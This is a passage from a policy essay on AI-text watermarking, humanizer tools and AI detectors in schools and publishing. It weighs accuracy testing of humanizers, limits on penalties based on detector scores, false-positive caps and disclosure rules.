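Worse, someone could forge a watermark and make an honest writer look like a cheat. Search Engine Journal describes experiments in which researchers at ETH Zurich learned enough about the watermarks they tested to remove or imitate them, for under $50 and with an average success rate above 80%. Puccetti found that marks that survive heavy editing are also easier to misuse this way, because someone can change what a text says and leave the mark in place. Signed metadata is very hard to forge but easy to remove, so no single method meets all the law's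 requirements.

*The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes an interview in which Kalina Bontcheva, a co-chair of the code's drafting process, said that quality suffers only in very short texts, which is why the code uses a threshold of 200 tokens. But length is a crude safeguard for facts, because a long list of drug doses leaves less freedom in word choice than a short poem. In Ye and colleagues' test, errors caused indirectly by earlier words also became more common later in an answer. A rule that exempted names, numbers and quotations from the watermark would protect accuracy more directly than a minimum length.

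### Testing humanizers for accuracy

Regulators or consumer groups could cheaply test humanizers by counting how many facts each one preserves, then publish the results. If the damage comes mostly from poor tools, this would help people who use humanizers, including honest students who do so because they fear being falsely accused. It would also help readers, who can't tell when a humanizer has changed a date.

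One objection to such a test is that it would improve products designed to mislead readers. Students could use the official rating to choose a tool for cheating. If poor accuracy currently deters some people from using humanizers, better tools would weaken that deterrent. In the health example, readers would then see more articles with false bylines, though each article would be more reliable.

Companies might also design their tools to pass the test. A useful test would need human reviewers, and so would cost more, because counting alone can't catch changes in certainty, invented additions or altered relations between facts.

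A compromise would be to test all rewriting tools, including grammar checkers, translators and summarizers, without rating how well they evade detection. Most people who use these tools aren't trying to deceive anyone, but they still need to know whether a tool changes the facts in their text. Regulators could deal separately with companies that advertise their products as a way to deceive teachers.

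### Limiting penalties based on a score

A school could let a detector's score start an inquiry but never settle one. Schnell gives a reason for this besides the base rate. A result such as "98% AI-generated" may be the share of sentences that look AI-written, or a model's raw score on a scale from 0 to 100, even though it looks like the probability that an AI wrote the essay. Even a true probability would depend on how common AI essays were in the texts used to calibrate the detector, and they may be far more or less common in a particular class.

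An inquiry can also collect evidence from outside the text. A teacher can ask the student to explain an argument or say where a figure came from, which may also reveal altered facts. A student who can't explain why her essay says "centuries ago" when her notes say 15,000 years may not have read the humanized version.

The drawback is that more cheats go unpunished. Interviews take time, a confident student may do better in them than an anxious one, and autotyping software can fake a document's edit history. If students learn that a flag rarely leads to a penalty, the detector will deter fewer of them. A human judge also isn't necessarily fairer than a detector that wrongly flags one in ten thousand human-written texts.

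Jabarian and Imas suggest a more flexible rule, which they call a policy cap. The institution decides what false-positive rate it can tolerate, sets the detector's threshold to stay below it, and checks how many AI texts the detector still catches. In their 2025 test, only Pangram could meet a cap of 0.5% without losing much of its ability to detect AI text. That cap would still allow 50 false accusations among 10,000 honest essays, so a school might want a lower one before imposing serious penalties. The school also needs to measure the rate on writing like its own students', since a detector can do well on restaurant reviews and badly on essays by people writing in a second language.

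A second flag on the same student's work is weaker evidence than it seems. If errors were independent, a detector with a false-positive rate of 1% would wrongly flag both of a student's essays only once in 10,000 cases. But a student whose natural style resembles AI text is likely to be wrongly flagged both times, so a different kind of evidence is more useful than a second flag.

### Requiring disclosure

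A duty to disclose AI use directly addresses honesty about a text's origin. A separate note works with any style of writing, so an honest writer can be open about using AI and still write natural prose, without making the text less accurate. The writer can also use the note to explain what kind of help they had, which neither a detection score nor a watermark can show.

The weakness of a disclosure duty is that it relies on the people it is meant to restrain. Someone willing to humanize an essay to fool a teacher is unlikely to declare it. Without any way to catch false declarations, the duty mainly affects people who would have been honest anyway, so disclosure still needs some form of detection, even an imperfect one.

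Writers who disclose their use of AI can also lose readers. In the POLITICO report that Uuk summarizes, Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge points to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know that AI generated it. If readers reject an accurate, labeled article in favor of a humanized one with a false byline, the rule rewards the less honest writer and possibly the less accurate text. Publishers could reduce this problem by saying who checked the facts as well as whether an AI wrote the text.

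The rule also needs a threshold for how much AI help students must declare. If they must declare every corrected comma, nearly all of them will make the same declaration, and the teacher will learn nothing from it. A narrower rule could require disclosure only when the wording or ideas came mainly from an AI, with lighter penalties for students who disclose this than for those who hide it. If the penalties are the same, students have a reason to buy a humanizer to hide their AI use.
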